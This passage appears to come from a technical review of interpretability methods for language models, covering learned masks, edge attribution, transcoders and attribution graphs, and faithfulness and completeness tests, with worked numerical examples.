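The dictionary circuit was small enough for Caples and colleagues to infer a mistake the model might make. The circuit relied heavily on features that respond to any repeated word, whether or not the word is a key in the dictionary. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, and asked for the entry "Ethan". The correct output is an error message starting with "Traceback", but the model gave "Traceback" a probability of 7.8 percent and "1", the first digit of a number, 66 percent.

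The circuits do not show where the model computes anything. If the model needs a name at the end, the circuit must include a feature for that name at every SAE, even if the layers in between only pass it along. This made the indirect-object circuits large. The post is an interim report, and one reader found that its code miscalculated a running average, which added a random error to the logit differences. The reader could not tell how much this mattered.

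### Whether the advantage is special to SAE features

Another reader was surprised by the result. The masks resembled subnetwork probing, an older method that ACDC's developers had found to perform about as well as ACDC, and Syed and colleagues had found that ACDC did slightly worse than attribution patching. The reader suggested that the comparison with ACDC may have been unfair, because subnetwork probing removed nodes while ACDC removed edges, or that SAE features may have some property that favours masks. An experiment on neurons could test the second explanation.

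Caples and colleagues replied that they had measured faithfulness and completeness, whereas the earlier studies had measured overlap with circuits found by hand. They also thought it quite possible that using SAE features explained most of the discrepancy, but they had not run the comparison on neurons.

Later results make the second explanation less likely. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested their mask method, MAttr, on a benchmark whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and it beat every other method they tested, including integrated gradients, for both nodes and edges. *S^3martCirc* found a similar gap on the indirect-object task in a Llama model. Removing its 35 nodes lowered accuracy by 69 percent, while removing about 48 nodes chosen by integrated gradients lowered it by less than 6 percent. Masks can therefore outperform integrated gradients without SAE features, though SAE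 features might still change the size of the advantage, because neither study used the same masks as Caples and colleagues.

A third reader raised a problem that does apply to features. A mask with a penalty on its total size resembles lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Lasso tends to keep one variable from a strongly related group and can miss variables that matter only in combination. A mask may likewise keep one of several features that do the same job and drop the rest. The circuit would then work on its own, but the researcher would not know that the model has substitutes for the kept feature.

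### One ranking for every circuit size

Learned masks need more tuning than thresholds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists the penalty weight, the learning rate and the starting values as choices the researcher must make. An ordinary mask also produces a circuit of only one size, so comparing ten sizes means training at least ten masks.

MAttr removes the penalty and trains for all sizes at once. Each node has a learned score sᵢ, and each training step draws a random budget k, the number of nodes to keep. The mask is

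αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is whatever constant makes the αᵢ add up to k. With three nodes whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every node's value rises with the budget and the order never changes, so the result is a single ranking that the researcher can cut at any length.

This method is closely related to gradient scores. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient of the loss with respect to the method's scores equals the attribution patching score (the gradient times the change in activation), computed in the partly masked model and shifted to average zero. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match integrated gradients, except for a shift and a weighting along the path. Further training repeats the calculation as the other nodes'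 masks change, which lets interactions between nodes influence the ranking.

They also tried MAttr on SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, giving the error term its own score. The tasks included the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. They report strong results for features as well as for neurons and heads, both in overall performance and for small circuits. On the benchmark, MAttr scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95, but the score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and circuits that exactly matched the full model would score about 1. Higher scores are possible because a circuit without the nodes that oppose the right answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model. Arora and colleagues trained their masks to maximise this difference, whereas Caples and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's. The second objective seems better for explaining what the model does.

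Arora and colleagues used 5,000 steps to train a mask in their tests on features. With one pair of inputs per step, this would take about as much computation as 20,000 forward passes. That is more than attribution patching needs for 300 pairs in Pythia-70M but far less than integrated gradients needs in every sublayer, so training a mask is practical. It is probably the better choice for finding a small set of features that can perform the task. But a mask value does not measure the size or direction of a node's effect, so a researcher who wants to know what each feature contributes still needs the attribution scores.

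### Scoring the edges

A mask over nodes also doesn't identify the edges between them. When a reader asked where the arrows in the Gemma 9B diagrams came from, Caples and colleagues explained that the arrows only showed the direction in which attention can move information. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, estimate an effect for each edge.

Let u be an upstream node and d a node later in the computation. The exact effect of the edge comes from the following intervention. Work out the value that d would take if u had its patch value and every node between them kept its clean value. Then overwrite d with this value in the clean run and record the change in the metric. The linear estimate is

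(slope of m with respect to d) × (direct slope of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

The product of the last two factors estimates how much u directly changes d, and multiplying by the first converts this into a change in the metric. The edge covers only this direct effect, since u may also affect d through other nodes, which have their own edges.

Suppose d = 2u + 3k and k = 4u. Raising u by 1 raises d by 2 directly and raises k by 4, which adds 12 to d. The total slope of d with respect to u is therefore 14. Subtracting the slope through k, 3 × 4 = 12, leaves a direct slope of 2.

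If the metric has a slope of 0.05 with respect to d, and u rises by 4 between the clean and patch inputs, the edge from u to d scores 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.4. Without the subtraction it would score 2.8. The edge from u to k scores (0.05 × 3) × 4 × 4 = 2.4. The two edges leaving u add up to 2.8, which is u's score from attribution patching. In general, a node's score equals the sum of the scores of all its outgoing edges, including those that end at error nodes. The edge from k to d also scores 2.4 because it carries the same effect as the edge from u to k, so adding up all the edges in a graph would count some effects more than once.

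In a transformer, u and d are often features of the residual stream after two consecutive layers, and k is a feature of the MLP output in between. Without the subtraction, the edge between u and d would also include the effect that passes through the attention and MLP blocks.

An early version of the paper by Marks and colleagues computes the total slope and subtracts the product of slopes through each intermediate node, as in the example. This is correct as long as the intermediate nodes do not affect one another. Suppose u acts on k₁, k₁ on k₂ and k₂ on d, all with a slope of 1 and no other connections. The total slope is 1 and the direct slope should be 0. But the products through k₁ and k₂ are both 1, so subtracting them gives −1.

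This problem does not arise within a layer of Pythia, because the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the MLP reads the output of the same layer's attention block. The published version of the paper computes the direct slope by applying a stop gradient to all intermediate nodes, which gives the correct answer in both cases. In the first example, holding k constant leaves d = 2u plus a constant, so the slope is 2.

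The formula takes its slopes on the clean input, even though the node scores come from integrated gradients, so edge scores can contain the errors that integration was meant to reduce. Features that are inactive on the clean input cause a further problem. A late plural feature may have activation 0 on "The teacher" and still get a large node score. But its incoming edges depend on the slope of its activation, which is zero when the input to its ReLU is negative. Taken literally, the formula gives this feature no incoming edges on that pair and assigns the effect to the error node beside it. Including pairs in both directions would help, because the feature is active on the clean input in half of them.

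### Edges into error nodes

When d is a feature, one backward pass from its activation gives the slopes of that activation with respect to all the upstream nodes. An error node in Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates, so the same approach would take 512 backward passes for each error node on each input.

Marks and colleagues avoid this with a standard trick for Jacobian-vector products. A Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output coordinate with respect to every input. The edge score does not require the whole table, only its product with the metric's gradient at the error node. If A is that gradient and y(u) is the error vector, then

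A · ∇ᵤy = ∇ᵤ(A · y)

as long as A is constant. The right-hand side is the gradient of a single number, so it takes one backward pass. Together with the pass that computes A, this makes two.

For example, let the error vector y be (0.4u, −0.3u) and let A be (0.5, −1). The long way finds the slopes of both coordinates, 0.4 and −0.3, and combines them as 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.5. The short way forms A · y = 0.2u + 0.3u = 0.5u and takes its slope, which is also 0.5. The program has to freeze A before the second pass. A depends on u in a nonlinear model, so the program would otherwise differentiate A too and add a term that doesn't belong in the score.

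### Why the edges come last

Selecting the nodes before scoring any edges keeps the number of edges manageable. The 86 nodes in Pythia's relative-clause circuit form at most 3,655 pairs, whereas two full dictionaries of 32,768 features have more than a billion possible connections between them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that learned edge masks scale badly to SAE features partly because a mask needs one parameter for every candidate edge.

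Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, avoids gradients through the model. It records feature activations on many inputs and uses lasso regression to predict each later feature from a few earlier ones. On a benchmark of models with known circuits, its graphs of ordinary components were about as accurate as those from edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, and it ran faster. For SAE features, the evidence is mainly a case study. The regression uses only observed activations, so its edges show which features help predict others, and it may connect two features that share a cause even though neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues present the graph as a sketch of the strongest dependencies, and acknowledge that their method, unlike a mask, does not optimise faithfulness directly.

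The edges in the graphs by Marks and colleagues are estimates of causal effects, but they have been tested less than the nodes. The main faithfulness test ablates every node outside the circuit but keeps all connections among the remaining nodes, including those below the edge threshold.

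## Influence scores in graphs built from transcoders

The edge scores in Marks and colleagues' circuits are estimates, because the path between two features usually runs through an MLP whose response changes with its input. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that reads the layer's input and predicts its output. If they also hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on one prompt, they can compute the direct effect of one feature on another exactly. A node's influence combines these direct effects along every path from the node to the output.

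### Replacing the MLP

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, define a transcoder with almost the same equations as an SAE:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D f

Here x is the MLP's input, f is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the prediction of the MLP's output y. Training minimises the squared difference between y and ŷ plus a penalty on the feature activations. An SAE would instead be trained to reproduce x.

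The transcoder still contains a nonlinear function, the ReLU, but it acts on the features themselves, whereas the original MLP's nonlinearity acts on hidden neurons between one layer's features and the next layer's. An active feature's ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and no MLP nonlinearity remains between that feature and the next.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. Suppose feature u has the decoder (0.6, 0.8) and a later feature t has the encoder (1, 0.5). The weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If u has activation 3, it adds 3.0 to t's pre-activation, the input to t's ReLU. u's activation may differ on another prompt, but the weight stays at 1.0.

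Attention and normalisation are the remaining nonlinear steps. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix and adds up the results, weighted by its attention to each position. This is linear if the attention weights are constant, and normalisation is linear if its divisor is constant. Freezing means recording the weights and divisors on the prompt and treating them as constants. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.7 on the noun, it multiplies every contribution from the noun's features by 0.7, however active those features are. With the weights and divisors frozen, the pre-activation of every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

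Ge and colleagues used this to study a GPT-2 small feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket contributed 104.1 percent of the studied feature's activation at the "1" tokens and 314.2 percent at the "3". A share can exceed 100 percent because other contributions are negative. At the "3", for example, a feature for the closing bracket subtracts from the total because one bracket has already closed. On average, 83.8 percent of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head.

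### Dropping nodes during the backward pass

In a graph like this, Ge and colleagues score a node by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that activation. During the backward pass, their method, hierarchical attribution, deletes every node whose score is below a threshold. The usual procedure would delete nodes only after the pass is complete. Because hierarchical attribution does not continue the pass through a deleted node, earlier nodes get no credit for effects that depend on that node.

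Hierarchical attribution addresses the problem of orphaned features from the previous section, where an early feature stayed in the circuit although all ten later features that carried its effect had dropped out. It deletes the ten later features first. The early feature then scores zero, so the method deletes it too. The circuit no longer contains a useless node, but it still lacks the early feature's effect.

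On 20 indirect-object prompts and 30 thresholds, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the output logit than the usual procedure did with the same number of nodes. Ge and colleagues measured this recovery without ablating anything. They summed the scores of the nodes without inputs, which they prove add up to the value of the output in any such subgraph. They consider this an advantage because no backup components can switch on and confuse the measurement. But the sum only describes the frozen graph, and the model itself might behave differently with the other nodes removed.

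In the same year, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) also built graphs for single prompts from transcoders and stop gradients. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially the same. They added error nodes, a way of pruning the graph as a whole, and a new kind of transcoder.

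### Features that write to several layers

Ordinary transcoders, trained one layer at a time, tend to produce long chains of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. They suggest this happens because the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the model has to keep strengthening older information to prevent newer information from outweighing it.

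A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain with one feature. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all the features at or before it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} f_k

where f_k holds the feature activations at layer k. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

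Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs of the smaller model with its largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. Because this match is too low for studying the original model, they build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds the CLT's errors back as constants and freezes attention and normalisation. This local model reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, but it may respond differently to a change. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

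An attribution graph shows the direct effects in this local model. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs over the layers s writes to before t reads the residual stream. J_ℓ is a matrix that combines all the linear routes from s's position at layer ℓ to t's position and layer, through attention heads and along the residual stream.

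Suppose that s has activation 2 and writes (0.3, 0.1) to layer 1 and (0.2, 0.4) to layer 2. If t reads the stream at the same position in layer 3 with the encoder (1, 0.5), and J leaves vectors unchanged, the weight is

2 × (0.5, 0.5) · (1, 0.5) = 1.5

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. One backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges, so the whole graph takes about one pass per active feature, or on the order of a hundred per token. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the explanation stops when it reaches one. In the circuits of Marks and colleagues, a reader can trace the causes of an error node further back.

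### Adding up all the paths

To find which nodes matter most, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide each node's incoming weights by their total so that they add up to 1. The matrix A holds the results, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of 0.3 means the source provides 30 percent of the target's direct input.

Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of the path. A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is therefore

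B = A + A² + A³ + …

Edges only run forwards through the model, so no path goes on forever and the sum has finitely many nonzero terms. To get a closed formula, let S = I + B, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying S by A gives A + A² + A³ + …, which is B, or S − I. Rearranging AS = S − I gives (I − A)S = I, so S is the inverse of I − A and

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from feature f2 and 0.2 from feature f1, and f2 gets half of its input from f1 and half from an error node.

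| Node | Direct share of the output (A) | Share through f2 (A²) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
| f1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

The three influences add up to 1.8 because the path from f1 through f2 counts towards both features. This is the same double counting that occurs when someone adds indirect effects across layers. If there are several output tokens, a node's score is the average of its influences on them, weighted by their probabilities. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by these weights on the wrong side. Taken literally, it would give every node a score of zero, because no edges leave the output tokens.)

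Pruning then takes two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranking ones until they account for about 80 percent of the total.
2. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98 percent of the total.

In the example, f2 accounts for 44 percent of the total of 1.8, and f2 and f1 together account for 78 percent. Adding the error node would bring the share above 80 percent, so pruning removes that node. The second step recomputes the shares from the remaining nodes, so f1 now appears to supply all of f2's input. Only the original graph shows that half of that input was unexplained.

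A cut-off on cumulative influence keeps more nodes when the computation involves more of them, which neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed number of nodes does. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless call their values arbitrary. They chose them by hand to make the graphs readable, and typically ended up with a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, different cut-offs gave these graphs:

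| Node cut-off | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. After pruning, deleted nodes also count as errors.

### How much of the graph is error

The replacement score is stricter. It is the influence of the token embeddings on the output, which equals the total strength of the paths that don't start at an error node. If f1 in the example gets all its input from one token, the replacement score is 0.6 and the other 0.4 comes from the error.

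Completeness scores are usually much higher because they cover only one step back. If every node drew 90 percent of its input from explained sources, only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the influence traced back five steps would be free of errors.

Published scores vary a good deal. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, averaged theirs over 100 prompts. They compared their own method, which keeps a fixed number of features per token and lets any layer use them, with the usual way of making a CLT sparse, which combines a penalty with activation thresholds (JumpReLU). Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report approximate figures for smaller models.

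| Transcoder | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, one prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, same prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-layer with JumpReLU (Zhuo and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer TopK (Zhuo and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Cross-layer (Draye and colleagues) | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

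Even with the better method, nearly 40 percent of the influence in the 8-billion-parameter model starts at error nodes. More accurate reconstruction doesn't always raise the replacement score. The JumpReLU transcoder left 32 percent of the variance unexplained, more than any other version that Zhuo and colleagues trained, but its replacement score was the second highest of four. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for the replacement score and found the results unstable.

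Error nodes can dominate the graph on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input.

### How influence differs from an indirect effect

Influence is a share of path strength, so it has no sign or unit, unlike an indirect effect, which is a change in the metric. An influence of 0.6 doesn't mean that ablating the node would remove 60 percent of the output.

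The absolute values in A also hide cancellation. Suppose f1 is the only input to two features, one of which raises the output by 1.0 while the other lowers it by 0.9. Removing f1 would lower the output by 0.1, but its influence is 1, the highest possible. In the bracket example, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314 percent of the activation and everything else together contributed −214 percent. After taking absolute values, the opening bracket's share is at most 59 percent, and the shares no longer show that the rest reduced the activation on net. This is useful for a first selection, as it is in GradDrop, because cancelling nodes stay in the graph, where a researcher can examine them.

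Freezing attention also leaves out the causes of the attention patterns themselves. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why any attention head attended to it, which is that it also followed "Aunt". Activation patching at the first "Aunt" would detect this because it recomputes the attention patterns, and so would attribution patching as long as the softmax isn't saturated. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise attributed the answer "B" to a feature on option B but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

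Ge and colleagues recover some of these causes in a separate step. A head's match score, before the softmax, is a sum over pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. They used this to show that a head copying "M" after the second "Web" in a text about "WebM" relied on pairing a feature for "Web" with one for "the previous token was Web". The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

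Attribution graphs also contain only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing why the "unable to answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin. Attribution patching with a matched pair of inputs makes this kind of comparison automatically, because it scores every feature that is active on either input.

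### Checking the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding its decoder vector at each one could count its effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 does. To avoid this, they use a method called constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values, so only later layers recompute. They keep the attention patterns frozen throughout.

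When every feature was ablated on 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted how far the output probabilities moved better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation. Each feature's influence on later features also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating it had on them.

Part of this agreement is guaranteed. If A excites B and B excites C in a graph, ablating A will almost certainly weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights for that step. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, only the effects on C and the output really test the graph. The correlation of 0.72 does not separate these effects from the effect on B.

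Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole local replacement model with the original, a test whose result is less guaranteed by construction. They perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activation. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers the directions gradually became less similar, and the sizes sometimes diverged drastically. Larger CLTs did slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. The influence a graph shows between features a layer or two apart therefore deserves more confidence than the influence it shows along a long chain.

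Their case studies mostly confirm the direction of effects. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, which kept the tens digit and changed the last digit to the one 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, making the answer 92. To get visible effects, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

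*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides a better test of a path with several steps. It studies Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should say "an" because the next word will be "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" appeared to activate features for saying "a" or "an", which then made the right article more likely. Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts that the models had got wrong made it much more likely. These changes were much smaller when the researchers froze all the other features so that only direct effects remained, which supports the intermediate step in the graph.

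The features for the planned word had only a small share of the total influence, though the share was larger on "an" prompts that the model got right. Hanna and Ameisen explain that most of the influence probably belongs to features that promote both articles. These features raise "a" and "an" equally, so they don't affect which one the model chooses. A metric such as the difference between the two logits would cancel out their influence. The *circuit-tracer* software (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from single logits by default, covering up to ten likely next tokens, but it can also trace the difference between two logits.

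### Comparing ways to select cross-layer features

Researchers can rank a CLT's features by measures other than influence. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) used matched inputs to compare several methods that estimate or measure effects on a metric, but they did not include influence. For each prompt, they ran the replacement model with only the K highest-scoring features, counting a feature separately at each position where it occurs.

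Their gradient method, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), is attribution patching for features with several decoder vectors. It calculates the usual score for each decoder vector, using the metric's gradient at the layer that vector writes to, and sums the results. They also adapted RelP, which replaces gradients with modified coefficients, and tested measuring each feature's effect exactly, one feature at a time. The table gives the divergence between the pruned and original models' output probabilities on the indirect-object task; lower is better.

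| Selection method | Llama-3.2-1B, K = 50 | Llama, K = 200 | Gemma-2-2B, K = 50 | Gemma, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Single ablation | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Exact measurement was among the best methods for choosing 50 features, but choosing 200 hardly improved its results. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a single feature often changed nothing. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a nonzero effect, so beyond that point the ranking was effectively random. They attribute the lack of effect to redundancy among features and compensation by the rest of the model.

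Both are plausible in a CLT. Large CLTs often split one concept over many features. Ameisen and colleagues found three separate features for the word "digital" on one prompt. They group such features into "supernodes" before intervening because each one produces only part of the effect. But redundancy should usually leave a small effect rather than exactly zero, so limited numerical precision or a tolerance in the measurement may have contributed. That would also explain why gradients could still rank the same features, since a gradient can be nonzero when the effect is too small to show up in the output.

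RelP had no clear advantage over plain gradients, unlike in the tests on SAE features, possibly because the transcoder has already replaced the MLP nonlinearity that some of RelP's rules were meant to handle. On Llama with 50 features, RelP had a faithfulness (the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers) of 0.15, compared with 0.27 for FAP. With 200 features the scores were 0.37 and 0.43, and on Gemma the two methods were nearly equal. Scores varied so much between prompts that the smaller differences mean little. All the gradient-based methods gave similar results with about 400 features or more.

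FAP-Synergy tries to rescue features that only matter in combination. For a feature b just around the cut-off and a feature c safely above it, the synergy is

M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is the amount of the metric that the features recover. In Llama, a feature for words beginning with "J" had a synergy of +0.156 with a feature for given names, so the pair recovered more than the sum of their separate effects. With a feature for the name "Jacob" the synergy was −0.375, a sign that the two overlap. The method raises the rank of features with positive synergy and leaves the others alone. This lowered the divergence at K = 50 to about what FAP achieved with 75 features, but made almost no difference at K = 200.

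### The case against cross-layer transcoders

Every method that selects CLT features inherits whatever mechanism the CLT has learned. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Lange and colleagues, raises the concern that this mechanism may differ from the model's own. Zhuo and colleagues cite the post for the observation that an early feature can write to all later layers with little extra penalty in the training objective.

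Suppose something in layer 1 of the model causes something in layer 2. A per-layer transcoder needs an active feature in each layer to represent this. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single layer 1 feature that writes the outputs of both layers, provided that layer 2's output is predictable from layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the sparsity penalty on a feature is proportional to tanh(x), where x is the feature's activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors, times a constant. If x is 1 for each of two separate features, their tanh terms add up to 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. A single feature that writes both outputs has x = √2, which gives tanh(√2) = 0.89. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the graph will show one step even though the model takes two.

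Zhuo and colleagues' results fit this account. When their CLT could distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers, it used 13.8 in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. Much of the final layers' reconstruction came from features in earlier layers. This shows that CLTs use early features in place of later ones, but not that the resulting graphs misrepresent the model. The model might really derive those later outputs directly from the early features.

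On the Copenhagen prompt, per-layer transcoders gave a graph in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to that model.

They defend the design because merging repeated features makes graphs much easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature will break a long chain. They also hope that training the CLT on varied text, and to match every layer's output rather than only the final one, will keep it close to the real mechanism. In their perturbation tests, CLTs and per-layer transcoders were about equally faithful in direction. The per-layer transcoders had a smaller error after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their errors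 grew slightly faster after that.

Constrained patching cannot settle the dispute, because it holds the MLP outputs at the values the CLT predicts. Within the chosen layers, this imposes the shortcut on the model whether or not the model would otherwise use it. A more informative experiment would change only the early layer and check whether the later MLPs respond as the CLT predicts. Researchers can also build the same graph with per-layer transcoders, which cannot skip a layer in this way, and check whether the path they care about still appears.

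## Testing whether the selected features carry the behaviour

An indirect effect or an influence score describes one node. To find out whether the chosen nodes account for the behaviour together, researchers switch off the rest of the model and see how much of the metric survives. Marks and colleagues measure this with a circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average metric over a dataset, m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(∅) is the average when every node is ablated. If m(M) is 4, m(C) is 3.1 and m(∅) is 1, the faithfulness is (3.1 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.7, so the circuit recovers 70 percent of the performance lost when every node is ablated. Subtracting m(∅) excludes performance that remains without the circuit. Mean ablation preserves whatever the inputs have in common, so the metric may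 not fall to zero even when every node is ablated.

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Dropping nodes that push the model away from the right answer can raise it above 1, and a circuit made mostly of such nodes can have a negative score.

Completeness applies the same formula to the circuit's complement, M \ C, which is everything except the circuit. The researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running. If the metric then falls to 1.3, the score is (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.1. The ideal score is 0, because the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

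### Why good nodes can make a bad circuit

Two toy metrics from the discussion of integrated gradients show that a single node's effect does little to predict the result of either test. Both features have activation 1 on the input and 0 when ablated, and the proposed circuit contains only f₁.

| Metric | Effect of ablating f₁ alone | Faithfulness of the circuit | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
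| f₁ · f₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(f₁ + f₂, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the first metric, f₁ has the largest effect a node could have, but it contributes nothing once f₂ is removed. The circuit containing only f₁ still gets a perfect completeness score, because removing f₁ destroys the behaviour. With the second metric, ablating f₁ changes nothing, so any ranking by individual effects would discard it, even though f₁ alone reproduces the whole behaviour. The same circuit now gets the worst possible completeness score, because f₂ still produces the behaviour when f₁ is removed.

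A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Learned masks select nodes jointly and address the first case by optimising directly for faithfulness, but that objective does not require them to include f₂ in the second case.

### The agreement tests

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four kinds of sentence in which the model has to choose a verb:

| Structure | Example input | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
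|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the last two structures, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. In the relative-clause example, that noun differs in number from the subject, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong verb form.

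The researchers found each circuit using about 300 pairs of inputs and tested it on held-out pairs (40 per structure, according to a later replication). They set each ablated node to its average value at that position in the sentence. They varied the node threshold to get circuits of many sizes and measured each one.

The test excludes the first third of each circuit. Early features tend to respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences contain different words, so a circuit found on one set of nouns may lack the early features for another. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the scores mostly measure how the model uses grammatical number after detecting it. They provide little evidence about how the model recognises that a particular word is plural.

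About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. When Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from neurons, the individual coordinates of the same activation vectors, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance.

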